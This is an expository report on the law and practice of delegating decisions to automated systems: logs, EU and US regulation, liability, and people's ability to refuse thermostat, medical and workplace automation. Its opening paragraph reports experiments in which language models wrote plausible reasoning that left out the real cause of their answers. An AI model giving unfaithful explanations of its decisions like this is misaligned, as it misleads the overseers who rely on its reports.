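A language model can also give a reason for its decision, but that reason is more text from the same model and may not describe what caused the decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, and wrote plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time. Those models are now old, but the experiments show why an investigator should treat a model's explanation as a lead to check.

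Changing the inputs is a better way to check a program's stated reason. If a renewal program lists kidney disease as its reason for escalating a case, an engineer can run the case 100 times with the patient's original answers and 100 times with the kidney disease deleted. If the program escalates 90 times with it and 88 without, the stated reason made little difference. This test needs the complete inputs and the same version of the model.

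### Who holds the log

A device's manufacturer often keeps the most detailed log on its own servers, and it is also the company an injured person is most likely to sue. A clinic or plant can reduce this problem by writing a right to its own copy into the purchase contract, but a resident can't negotiate terms with the maker of a thermostat. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled users of connected products to the data those products generate. The act covers raw readings better than the results a company's software computes from them, so an owner may learn what the temperature was but not why the program turned the heating off.

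### Reporting incidents, and the gap at home

An American manufacturer that learns that its medical device may have caused a death or serious injury generally has 30 days to report it to the FDA. A hospital or nursing home has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. Physicians' offices have no such duty, even though the autonomous eye exam was meant for primary care offices.

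The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The rule doesn't cover near misses, such as a robot arm stopping a centimetre from someone's head. Plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals must also start investigating within 48 hours any event that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, even if nobody was hurt, and keep the investigation report for five years.

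People at home have no duty to report incidents. The maker of a consumer product must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but it usually learns of defects from customer complaints. Reporting rules cover home medical devices better, which is how the FDA learned of the injuries associated with Abbott's glucose sensors. Neither scheme covers a mistaken payment or a message sent to the wrong person, because these errors injure nobody. When Eight Sleep's beds stopped responding in 2025, the public record came from journalists and a non-profit catalogue of AI incidents.

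European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, but its definition of a deployer, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A care home that installs a high-risk system has to monitor it and report serious incidents, while a daughter who installs the same system in her father's flat has neither duty.

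### The EU AI Act

The Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as software that sorts emergency patients or allocates work according to employees' behaviour. Others are high-risk because they are products that need an independent safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or safety components of such products. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the duties will apply to the first group from 2 December 2027 and to the second from 2 August 2028.

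A system already on the market when the duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit of a diagnostic device in July 2028 can keep selling identical units for years. It also gives the company a reason to put off significant improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this may cover some used in public hospitals.

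Article 12, one of the three articles that matter most for delegated decisions, requires a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. It doesn't expressly require an eye-screening program to record who reviewed a case.

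According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. When stopped, the system should halt "in a safe state", which is easy for an eye-screening program but hard for an insulin pump.

Article 26 covers use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer's duties include following the provider's instructions and assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article specifies what share of errors the overseer must catch, even though experiments suggest that many overseers catch few.

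Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for the eye exam, because patients with a healthy result are told to return in 12 months. If the next exam revealed a disease that the first had missed, a clinic that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs from the first exam.

Many of the devices in homes and plants fall outside these duties. A thermostat that follows a fixed rule written by an engineer is probably not an AI system under the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, unless a failure would endanger people. There is therefore a good argument that a controller like the one at ENEOS, which saves steam while separate interlocks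 protect the plant, falls outside the high-risk rules. The argument would weaken if the interlocks could not contain the controller's worst possible error.

### Machines under the Machinery Regulation

The July amendments remove machinery, but not medical devices, from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Articles 12, 14 and 26 will therefore not apply to a robot's AI safety system just because it is part of a machine. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them.

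The duties in Article 26 may still disappear. The Commission has to reflect the Act's technical requirements and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but it does not have to reflect Article 26. A factory that buys a robot with an AI safety system would have no duty under these provisions to assign a competent overseer, although general workplace law may require something similar.

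The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III contains rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The maker must enable the recording of data on "the safety related decision-making process" of safety software, and the data must remain available for one year. It must also "be possible at all times to correct the machinery". For all machines, a log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover the five years after each upload.

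The first rule turns an operating limit into law, but its strength depends on how the maker defines the task. Defining a humanoid's task as "move brackets from bin A to tray B" restricts it a great deal, while "handle objects of up to 10 kg" restricts it very little. The term "self-evolving" is also open to argument. A robot that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but a model that its maker trained and then froze before sale may not. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, reads the term as an attempt to capture AI without a fixed definition. On that reading the frozen model would probably count, since most AI in machines is frozen before sale.

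Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change using the example of a forklift whose AI fails to detect a colleague, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The article goes too far in claiming that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because the one-year log is one. But its concern about evidence is sound. The Regulation provides for that log "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so it gives the driver no right to see the log.

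Most household appliances fall outside the Regulation, presumably including robot vacuums. It is unclear whether a humanoid robot that loads the dishwasher also counts as a household appliance. Electrically operated furniture is covered, so the motorised base of a smart bed would have to meet the rule that losing a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A bed stuck at an angle overnight would be uncomfortable, but it could endanger someone who can't get out unaided.

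### Advice or device in American law

In the United States, much depends on whether software advises a clinician or counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some advisory software from the device rules in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets the exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), exempt software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the software must support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently rather than rely primarily on them.

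The eye exam does not meet the first of these conditions because it analyses a photograph. A program like CORA, which answers a dermatologist's written question and cites its sources, could meet all of them. Software that questions a patient and sends a prescription renewal to the pharmacy would be hard to exempt because no clinician reviews its reasons. In a staged release like Utah's, the same software could qualify more easily in the first stage, when a physician approves each case, than in the third.

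The FDA used to expect exempt software to offer several options. Under its January guidance, it intends not to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, if only one is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter point out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a program that estimates future heart risk from blood pressure, smoking and laboratory results can be exempt, but becomes a device if it predicts an imminent event. Doctors have less time to question such a warning. The exemption still assumes that clinicians will check the software's reasons if they can, which CORA's users did not always do.

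In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, publishing a discussion paper that sets no rules. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper's approach would base the level of scrutiny on a device's clinical significance and autonomy, and would test competence in a way loosely modelled on physicians' training. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the range of autonomy runs from producing a risk score to prescribing. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

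American employers' safety duties apply whether or not a machine uses AI. Employers have a general duty to protect workers, and OSHA requires them to cut a machine's power and lock it off before most maintenance. A plant that handles large quantities of a flammable gas such as butadiene also needs a written procedure for assessing changes to its process. Replacing manual control of a distillation column with a learned controller would almost certainly count as such a change.

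### Who answers for one wrong decision

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether installed in a device or run in the cloud. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The maker also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

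Suppose a home assistant preheats the oven in an empty house and the kitchen burns down, a screening program clears a patient who then loses their sight, or a robot arm strikes a worker. In each case, liability depends on what the records show.

| What the records show | Oven fire | Missed eye disease | Robot injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system broke a limit in force | Assistant's provider | Software maker | Robot's maker, or the maker of a failed safety part |
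| Someone set the limits wrongly | Account holder, perhaps with the oven's maker | Clinic, if the patient was outside the approved group | Installer who set the separation distance |
| Someone ignored a clear warning | Account holder | Clinician or clinic | Employer in most cases |
| Everything worked as specified | Home insurer | Possibly nobody | Employer's no-fault insurance |

The case in the last row is the hardest for patients. Clinics know from the eye exam's trial that it will miss some cases, so one miss doesn't prove a defect. The patient would have to show that the version in use missed more cases than the maker had stated, or that the warnings were inadequate. Proving either would take data on many patients, which the patient does not have.

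An American worker injured by a robot usually receives medical costs and part of their wages without proving fault, and in exchange generally can't sue the employer. Their lawyer will therefore consider claims against the robot's maker and installer. If the log shows that the robot began to stop at a distance of 0.8 m when it needed 1.06 m, the lawyer will need to find out who entered the 0.8 m setting.

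The Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If the assistant pays a fake electricity bill, the family therefore has to rely on payment law and the provider's terms. American banks can treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave someone else the means to make it, but it is unsettled how this applies to a software agent. The Directive also exempts free software that volunteers develop outside any business, so a family that builds its own system may have nobody to claim against.

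Claims can outlast the records they depend on.

| EU law | Applies | Records | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk by use | From 2 December 2027 | Automatic logs | At least 6 months |
| AI Act, built into products | From 2 August 2028 | Automatic logs | At least 6 months |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Safety decisions; safety software versions | 1 year; 5 years |
| Product Liability Directive | To products sold after 9 December 2026 | What a court orders a company to disclose | Claims for up to 10 years, or 25 for some slow injuries |

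A company that deletes a log after the minimum legal retention period has not refused to disclose it, so courts will have to decide whether the missing log counts against the company or the patient. A careful provider would keep logs of medical decisions for at least ten years.

### Malpractice and insurance

A patient who sues a clinician must show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonable professional and that this caused the harm. Following software's advice is not a defence if a reasonable physician would have noticed the error. Rejecting the advice can also be risky. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 73% sided with the patient if AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A log of every disagreement therefore gives clinicians a reason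 to agree with the software, because only overrides that turn out badly can end up in court.

In 2008, the US Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law blocks many state-law claims against makers of medical devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Makers of devices that reach the market by a quicker route generally don't have that protection. Patients harmed by the same error in two insulin pumps can therefore have different rights, depending on which review each pump went through.

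Insurers have to put a price on these risks. For a company that renews prescriptions, the expected cost of claims is:

cost per renewal = chance of a dangerous renewal × chance it causes harm × chance the patient claims × average payment

As an illustration with invented rates, if 0.5% of renewals are dangerous, a tenth of those cause harm, a tenth of the injured patients claim and the average payment is $200,000, claims would cost $10 a renewal. That is more than double the $4 that Doctronic charged at launch. If only 0.05% are dangerous, claims would cost $1 a renewal. An insurer would want a company's review data before quoting a price, which gives the company a commercial reason to measure its errors honestly. Other insurers may decline the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026.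 A business that relies on its general liability policy should check whether it still covers the software.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waived some licensing rules for Doctronic, but their agreement preserves every legal remedy for anyone the AI harms and requires the company to cover the state's losses from any claims. Doctronic must also have the financial resources to run the service responsibly, though the agreement does not specify an insurance policy or amount. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had bought malpractice cover for the AI.

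The provisions on records are weaker. Doctronic promises to log every decision point, but the agreement sets no minimum period for keeping the logs. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that would require it to give each patient access to their medical records. An injured patient keeps the right to sue but may need a court order, or a request under federal privacy law, to find out what happened.

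Under the agreement, the state also will not discipline a physician who was only the named prescriber on a renewal and had no direct contact with the patient. That makes sense for a physician who never saw the case, although it doesn't stop the patient from suing. But a physician who takes the extra care of examining a renewal before approving it has done more than act as the named prescriber, and may lose the protection.

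### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger that the person nearest to an automated system will be blamed when it fails, although they had little control over it. She called this the *moral crumple zone*, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the companies behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only the command sent to the valve. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, part of the reactor core melted, and much of the blame fell on them.

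In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to an automated drug cabinet for the sedative Versed. Such cabinets normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has approved it for the patient. When Vaught could not find the sedative, she used the cabinet's override, typed two letters and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient, a 75-year-old woman, died. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital settled with the family and faced no criminal charges.

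Part of this fits Elish's account. Nurses were routinely overriding the cabinets while the hospital changed its records system, and the cabinet offered a paralysing drug after Vaught typed only two letters. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, has since urged hospitals to require at least five. But Vaught had the information and the authority to stop, and missed several chances to do so. The vial had a warning on its cap that it held a paralysing agent, and the drug was a powder that had to be mixed, whereas Versed is a liquid. The hospital and the cabinet's maker had made the mistake easier, but only Vaught faced criminal charges.

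The case also supports the main argument for having a named person answer for each decision, which is that somebody then has a reason to be careful. A nurse who reads the label can stop an error that the cabinet misses. If a hospital, a software company and a dozen engineers share responsibility, each can assume that another will check, as apparently happened with alarms in the Swedish emergency departments.

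That argument holds only if the named person can affect the outcome. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The nurse could most easily have checked the label on the vial, while the hospital or the maker could most easily have changed the two-letter search. A physician cannot prevent harm from a renewal that carries their name but that nobody showed them, however careful the threat of a lawsuit makes them. Punishment can also lead people to report fewer mistakes. Vaught reported hers promptly, and the American Nurses Association warned after the verdict that prosecuting such errors would discourage others from doing the same.

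Responsibility could instead fall on a named person closer to the decisions that matter. European law already requires makers of medical devices to have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, and forbids the company to put that person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly. A company whose software renews prescriptions could name someone in a similar position, with access to all the logs and the power to stop the software. That person could be held to account for the threshold, the drug list and the size of the monthly sample, and the physicians for the cases they had read.

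## What residents, patients and workers can refuse

Compensation comes after the harm. To protect themselves from a machine's decisions beforehand, people need to know that a machine is deciding and be able to refuse the decision or appeal to someone who can change it. Usually someone else has set the machine's operating limits. A utility chooses how far a thermostat may move, a hospital buys the software that sorts its patients, and a factory manager sets the pace that a scheduling program must meet.

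### Thermostats that the utility can adjust

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. O'Connor (2026) explains in *Electricity Demand Response*, a brief for Colorado's legislature, that in an emergency utilities may cut power to one region after another to prevent a larger failure. Paying customers to use less for a few hours is usually better, and an internet-connected thermostat lets the utility make the reduction itself.

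Salt River Project, a utility in the Phoenix area, can remotely adjust more than 100,000 thermostats. Davis-Young (2025), in *Arizona utilities offering payments for thermostat control when power grid strained*, describes one customer whose house the utility cools slightly in advance six or seven times a summer. It then raises the setting by about 4°F (2.2°C) for a couple of hours in the hot afternoon. She can turn the cooling back up. She gets $50 for joining and $25 a year. The utility cuts demand by up to 125 megawatts at a time, or about 1.25 kilowatts per thermostat. Only about 10% of its customers had enrolled after five years.

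Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022) reports that customers in Xcel Energy's Colorado programme could normally override a thermostat adjustment, but not in certain situations. Few customers had noticed this exception. On 30 August 2022, an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with hot weather, and about 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that this had never happened in the programme's six years. One thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some people reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. Denver7 later found that a woman in Greeley had paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner had broken.

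Xcel said customers knew about the exception when they enrolled. Tony Talarico, who had tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home, said he had no idea. Both can be true, since people forget a term that nobody has used for six years. The exception is defensible, because a warm house is better than a blackout. But customers who agree to it should get a reminder each summer and a clear message when it is in force.

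Xcel Energy now promises customers on its sign-up page that they can "opt out of any event, any time", without mentioning emergencies. In August 2026, however, The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* described a video in which a woman said her thermostat would not go below 79°F because the grid was under stress. The Daily Dot couldn't verify the video, which may concern an older event, so it is unclear whether Xcel can still lock thermostats.

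Other utilities mostly let customers refuse. Seattle City Light promises in its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* never to override a customer's decision to opt out. Efficiency Works, a programme in Colorado, typically changes the thermostat setting by 2°F or less for at most four hours, and customers can decline any event. Under terms it revised in August, though, it may remove people who take part too little (Efficiency Works, 2026), so customers can refuse occasionally without penalty but may lose the yearly reward if they refuse often. Some programmes elsewhere still have events that nobody can decline. The thermostat maker Sensi lists these as "Mandatory Events" on its help page *How can I opt out of an Active Savings Event?*

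A right to refuse also depends on what the screen shows. During a heatwave in Wisconsin in July 2026, a We Energies customer tried to lower her thermostat, which was at 77°F. According to TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program*, the Google Nest display showed a warning that she could lose rewards, so she left it alone. About 20 minutes later the thermostat showed 83°F. The utility says that customers can override its adjustments without losing anything. It also limits each adjustment of the setting to 4°F, but a house can get hotter than its setting if the air conditioner can't keep up.

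### When nobody objects

With landlords' agreement, Austin Energy, the city-owned utility in Austin, Texas, enrolled tenants by default in a scheme covering their thermostats and water heaters. *Splitting The Split Incentive* (Hernandez, Teng and colleagues) reports that this raised enrolment from an average of 2% to 90% per property. Staff told the tenants about the scheme, and tenants could override any control event without penalty or leave altogether. They opted out 71 of the 927 thermostats and none of the 2,001 water heater controllers.

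A count of zero in 2,001 doesn't show that every tenant approved. A tank keeps water hot for hours, so many tenants may never have noticed. Others may not have known they had a choice, since they had never made one.

A Canadian experiment gives better evidence on what it means when people don't refuse. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) paid about 1,000 households to use less electricity during three-hour events, three or four times a month for 17 months. One group had to turn things down by hand, and another could use a phone app. In the third group, the utility reduced consumption automatically unless households pressed a button to cancel. Consumption fell by 4.8% in the app group, 5.3% in the manual group and 26.3% in the automatic group. The reduction was about five times as large when households took part by default.

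Inattention explains much of this, but households in the automatic group don't seem to have secretly wanted to refuse. Those that never opened the app on the day of an event cut their use by about 22%, while those that opened it, and so could see the cancel button, cut theirs by 25%. If many had resented the reductions, those that opened the app should have cancelled more often. These households had volunteered, however, so the result is weaker evidence about Austin's tenants.

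People say they would rather adjust their heating and cooling themselves than let the utility do it. In an American survey described by Energy Central, 79% said they would probably adjust their own heating for a small payment, and 59% would let the utility do it. An earlier survey on air conditioning found that 60% would adjust it themselves and 31% would let the utility do it. The Canadian result suggests that many of the people who choose to make the adjustments themselves would forget to do so.

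Some companies try to make the adjustments too small to notice. About 5 million American customers let the firm Renew Home shift their thermostats throughout the day to avoid expensive hours or use cleaner power. St. John, in *As utility costs rise, can 'background' smart thermostats offer relief?*, quotes one of its managers saying the aim is for the changes "to really be imperceptible". Customers can cancel at any time, but they are unlikely to refuse a particular change they can't feel, so their control rests almost entirely on their decision to sign up.

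### Homes with one account holder

In a shared home, one person may sign up for a system that leaves someone else too hot. In a 2019 study of 18 people in shared smart homes, Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Most of the participants were installers themselves, so the study probably underrepresents the experience of everyone else in the home.

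Residents who don't hold the account for a smart home system can usually ask the account holder to change a setting, or adjust the thermostat by hand. Their position is much worse if the account holder is hostile. In 2018 Nellie Bowles of *The New York Times* interviewed victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers and shelter workers, who described air conditioners that switched themselves off and a front door whose code changed every day. A former partner who has moved out may still control the heating through the account. A wall control that always overrides the app protects the other residents better than any setting in the app. They should also be able to see who made each change.

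Older people often live with device settings that their children chose. For a 2020 paper, Clara Berridge and Terrie Fox Wetle interviewed older people and their adult children about cameras, sensors and location tracking. The children liked the devices more than their parents did, and underestimated how well their parents could understand the technology. A parent who agrees to a device just to end an argument has given only weak consent.

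Refusal is a harder question when a person has dementia and may be unable to weigh the choice. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires everyone to presume that an adult can decide until there is evidence otherwise. Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider less restrictive options. A sensor that alerts a relative when the front door opens at 3 a.m. restricts a person much less than a camera in the bedroom, and may prevent the same accident.

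Minnesota's law on cameras in nursing homes lets residents refuse monitoring even if they can't consent to it. A representative may consent for a resident whom a medical professional judges unable to understand the monitoring, but only if the resident has not objected by speech or gesture. Roommates must consent too, and residents can have the camera turned off while they bathe or dress. A family that puts the same camera in a parent's own flat needs no consent form under this law, and the parent may have nobody outside the family to complain to.

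### What patients can see and decline

Patients consent to an examination or treatment, but seldom to the software used in it. Hospitals choose the software, and its maker usually sets the decision threshold. If a program clears a patient's X-ray, the patient may see only a normal report.

Since January 2026, a Texas law has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in a health service or treatment. California's narrower rule requires messages about a patient's health written by generative AI to disclose that fact and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them first. The exemption relies on the professional checking the message properly, which the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt.

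The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert lists this duty among those for which lawmakers agreed fixed dates in 2026. The duty covers software that triages emergency patients, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a European clinic would not have to tell patients about its eye-screening program under this provision.

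Knowing that a system is automated is of limited use to people who have no alternative. A Utah patient can ask for a physician at any point in Doctronic's prescription renewal process with little inconvenience. A patient with diabetes who declines an automated eye exam may have to visit a specialist instead. In the American trial, most of the young people referred to a specialist never went, so declining the automated exam can mean having no exam.

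Surveys find that people's attitudes depend on who makes the final decision. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. People are more favourable to software that only advises. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 497 German adults about software that would advise a remote emergency physician, who would still make every decision. Among the 312 people included in the score, average agreement with statements in favour of the software was 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 4.

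That figure is slightly too high because the researchers removed 15 respondents as statistical outliers. These must have been strong opponents, since people with the highest possible score stayed in. Including the 15 would lower the average to about 2.8. The volunteers also don't represent the German population, because some were recruited through a popular science magazine and a patient organisation.

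In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in Britain, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. All of them worried about harm from medical AI, including the loss of human autonomy and practical barriers for people with disabilities or limited English. They held regulators mainly responsible for addressing such harm.

Many physicians also want stronger oversight of AI. In a late 2024 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 physicians, 47% ranked it first among the regulatory steps that would increase their trust in AI. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, and 35% were more enthusiastic than concerned about it.

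### Software that sets the pace of work

In a factory, the employer sets the software's limits, and workers have to keep up with it. The software may assign people to stations, set the time for each task, draw up shifts and flag anyone who falls behind. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers for a 2025 report and found that 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. But the definition was broad and included programs that only monitor working hours.

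Most evidence on the effects of machine-assigned work comes from warehouses, where every scan is time-stamped, and some of it is favourable. In 2022, Bing Bai and colleagues published a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Half the workers received their lists of items from a machine and half from a person, although the same rule produced both lists. Workers thought the machine's assignments were fairer, perhaps because a supervisor can have favourites, and those who received them picked about 16% to 18% faster.

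The worry is that the software sets a pace that injures workers. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The staff also described internal Amazon studies that linked speed to injuries, and said the company had rejected changes the studies recommended. Amazon disputed the findings and said it had no fixed quotas. The comparison with the industry average can't separate the software's effect from that of heavy lifting or of how carefully a company records its injuries.

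Workers' rights to contest these systems vary widely:

- In California, warehouse employers must describe any quota in writing, and workers can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. They need not meet a quota that prevents them from taking breaks or using the toilet. The law doesn't cover someone on an assembly line.
- In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before introducing technology that can monitor performance.
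- Under the EU's AI Act, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.
- EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It gives people who work through apps an explanation and a human review of important automated decisions, but does nothing for ordinary factory staff.

American workers may also refuse a dangerous task, but only if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and there is no time to call an inspector. This doesn't cover gradual injuries, such as a shoulder that wears out over two years at a fast station. The operators at ENEOS had more power to refuse because they could switch the controller off themselves.

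### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right against automated decisions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person give their view, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. These decisions can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

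Applied to the systems in homes, hospitals and factories, the article covers less than its wording might suggest.

| Decision | Does Article 22 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A utility warms a house by 2°C for two hours | Almost certainly not | The effect is too small |
| Software clears a patient's eyes and nobody else looks | Probably | It affects access to care |
| A physician considers an AI's renewal and approves it | No | A person has decided |
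| A physician approves every renewal within seconds | Probably | The approval is a formality |
| A program gives a worker the next task | Probably not | One task matters little, though a year of them may matter a lot |
| A program dismisses a worker who misses a target | Yes | Losing a job is a legal effect |
| A daughter's sensor system watches her father at home | No | The GDPR exempts purely household activity |

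Courts have made it harder for organisations to avoid the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a triage score that nurses nearly always follow might count as one. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had dismissed drivers automatically, because human involvement was little more than symbolic.

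The larger gap is that the article applies to each decision separately, so a scheduling program that gives a worker slightly worse shifts every week may never make a decision significant enough to contest.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the article as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would have made clear that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Industry groups welcomed it, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that it moved away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EU governments then appeared to drop the change from their own draft. In late May they were still negotiating the package and discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).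 Britain has already relaxed its own version in a 2025 act, which permits most automated decisions if people can contest them and sets stricter rules for sensitive data.

### Does delegation give people more freedom?

One view is that handing over chores frees people for choices they care about. The clearest support comes from Daly and colleagues' trial of a fully closed-loop insulin system, in which nine in ten participants said they spent less time managing their condition. In the Canadian households, keeping control by hand took more effort. The few people in the manual group who saved a lot of electricity opened the app on about half of all days, while the best savers in the automatic group opened it on 31% of days.

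The opposing view is that a choice people rarely revisit is hardly a choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of the "nudge", argue that a default leaves people free as long as they can refuse it easily and cheaply. The legal scholar Karen Yeung replied in 2017 that software can keep adjusting its defaults to each person without their seeing it, which makes the freedom to refuse much less meaningful. Renew Home's daily changes fit Yeung's description, though they move the temperature by only a degree or two. More is at stake for a warehouse worker who can't see how a program sets the pace of work.

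The evidence on defaults is strong because the Canadian trial randomised its events and found a fivefold difference. Whether that difference is a loss of freedom depends on what people would choose if they thought about it, and most of the automatic group seem to have been content. The insulin trial was small, and its participants saved time but worried more about low glucose. They were also well placed to benefit, because the same people gave up the decisions and gained the time. A user of CamDiab's newer system can take mealtime decisions back before the next meal. An Austin tenant can similarly override an event, but the landlord, who earns $5 a year for each device, made the original choice.

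Workers often can't take a decision back from a smart system, though letting them do so may not be as expensive as employers tend to assume. In an experiment at 28 Gap clothing stores in the United States, reported by Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues in 2022, some stores kept shift times more consistent and let staff swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Sales in those stores rose by 7% and labour productivity by 5%. The same stores also gave some staff more guaranteed hours and added workers at busy times, so the gains can't all be attributed to the app.
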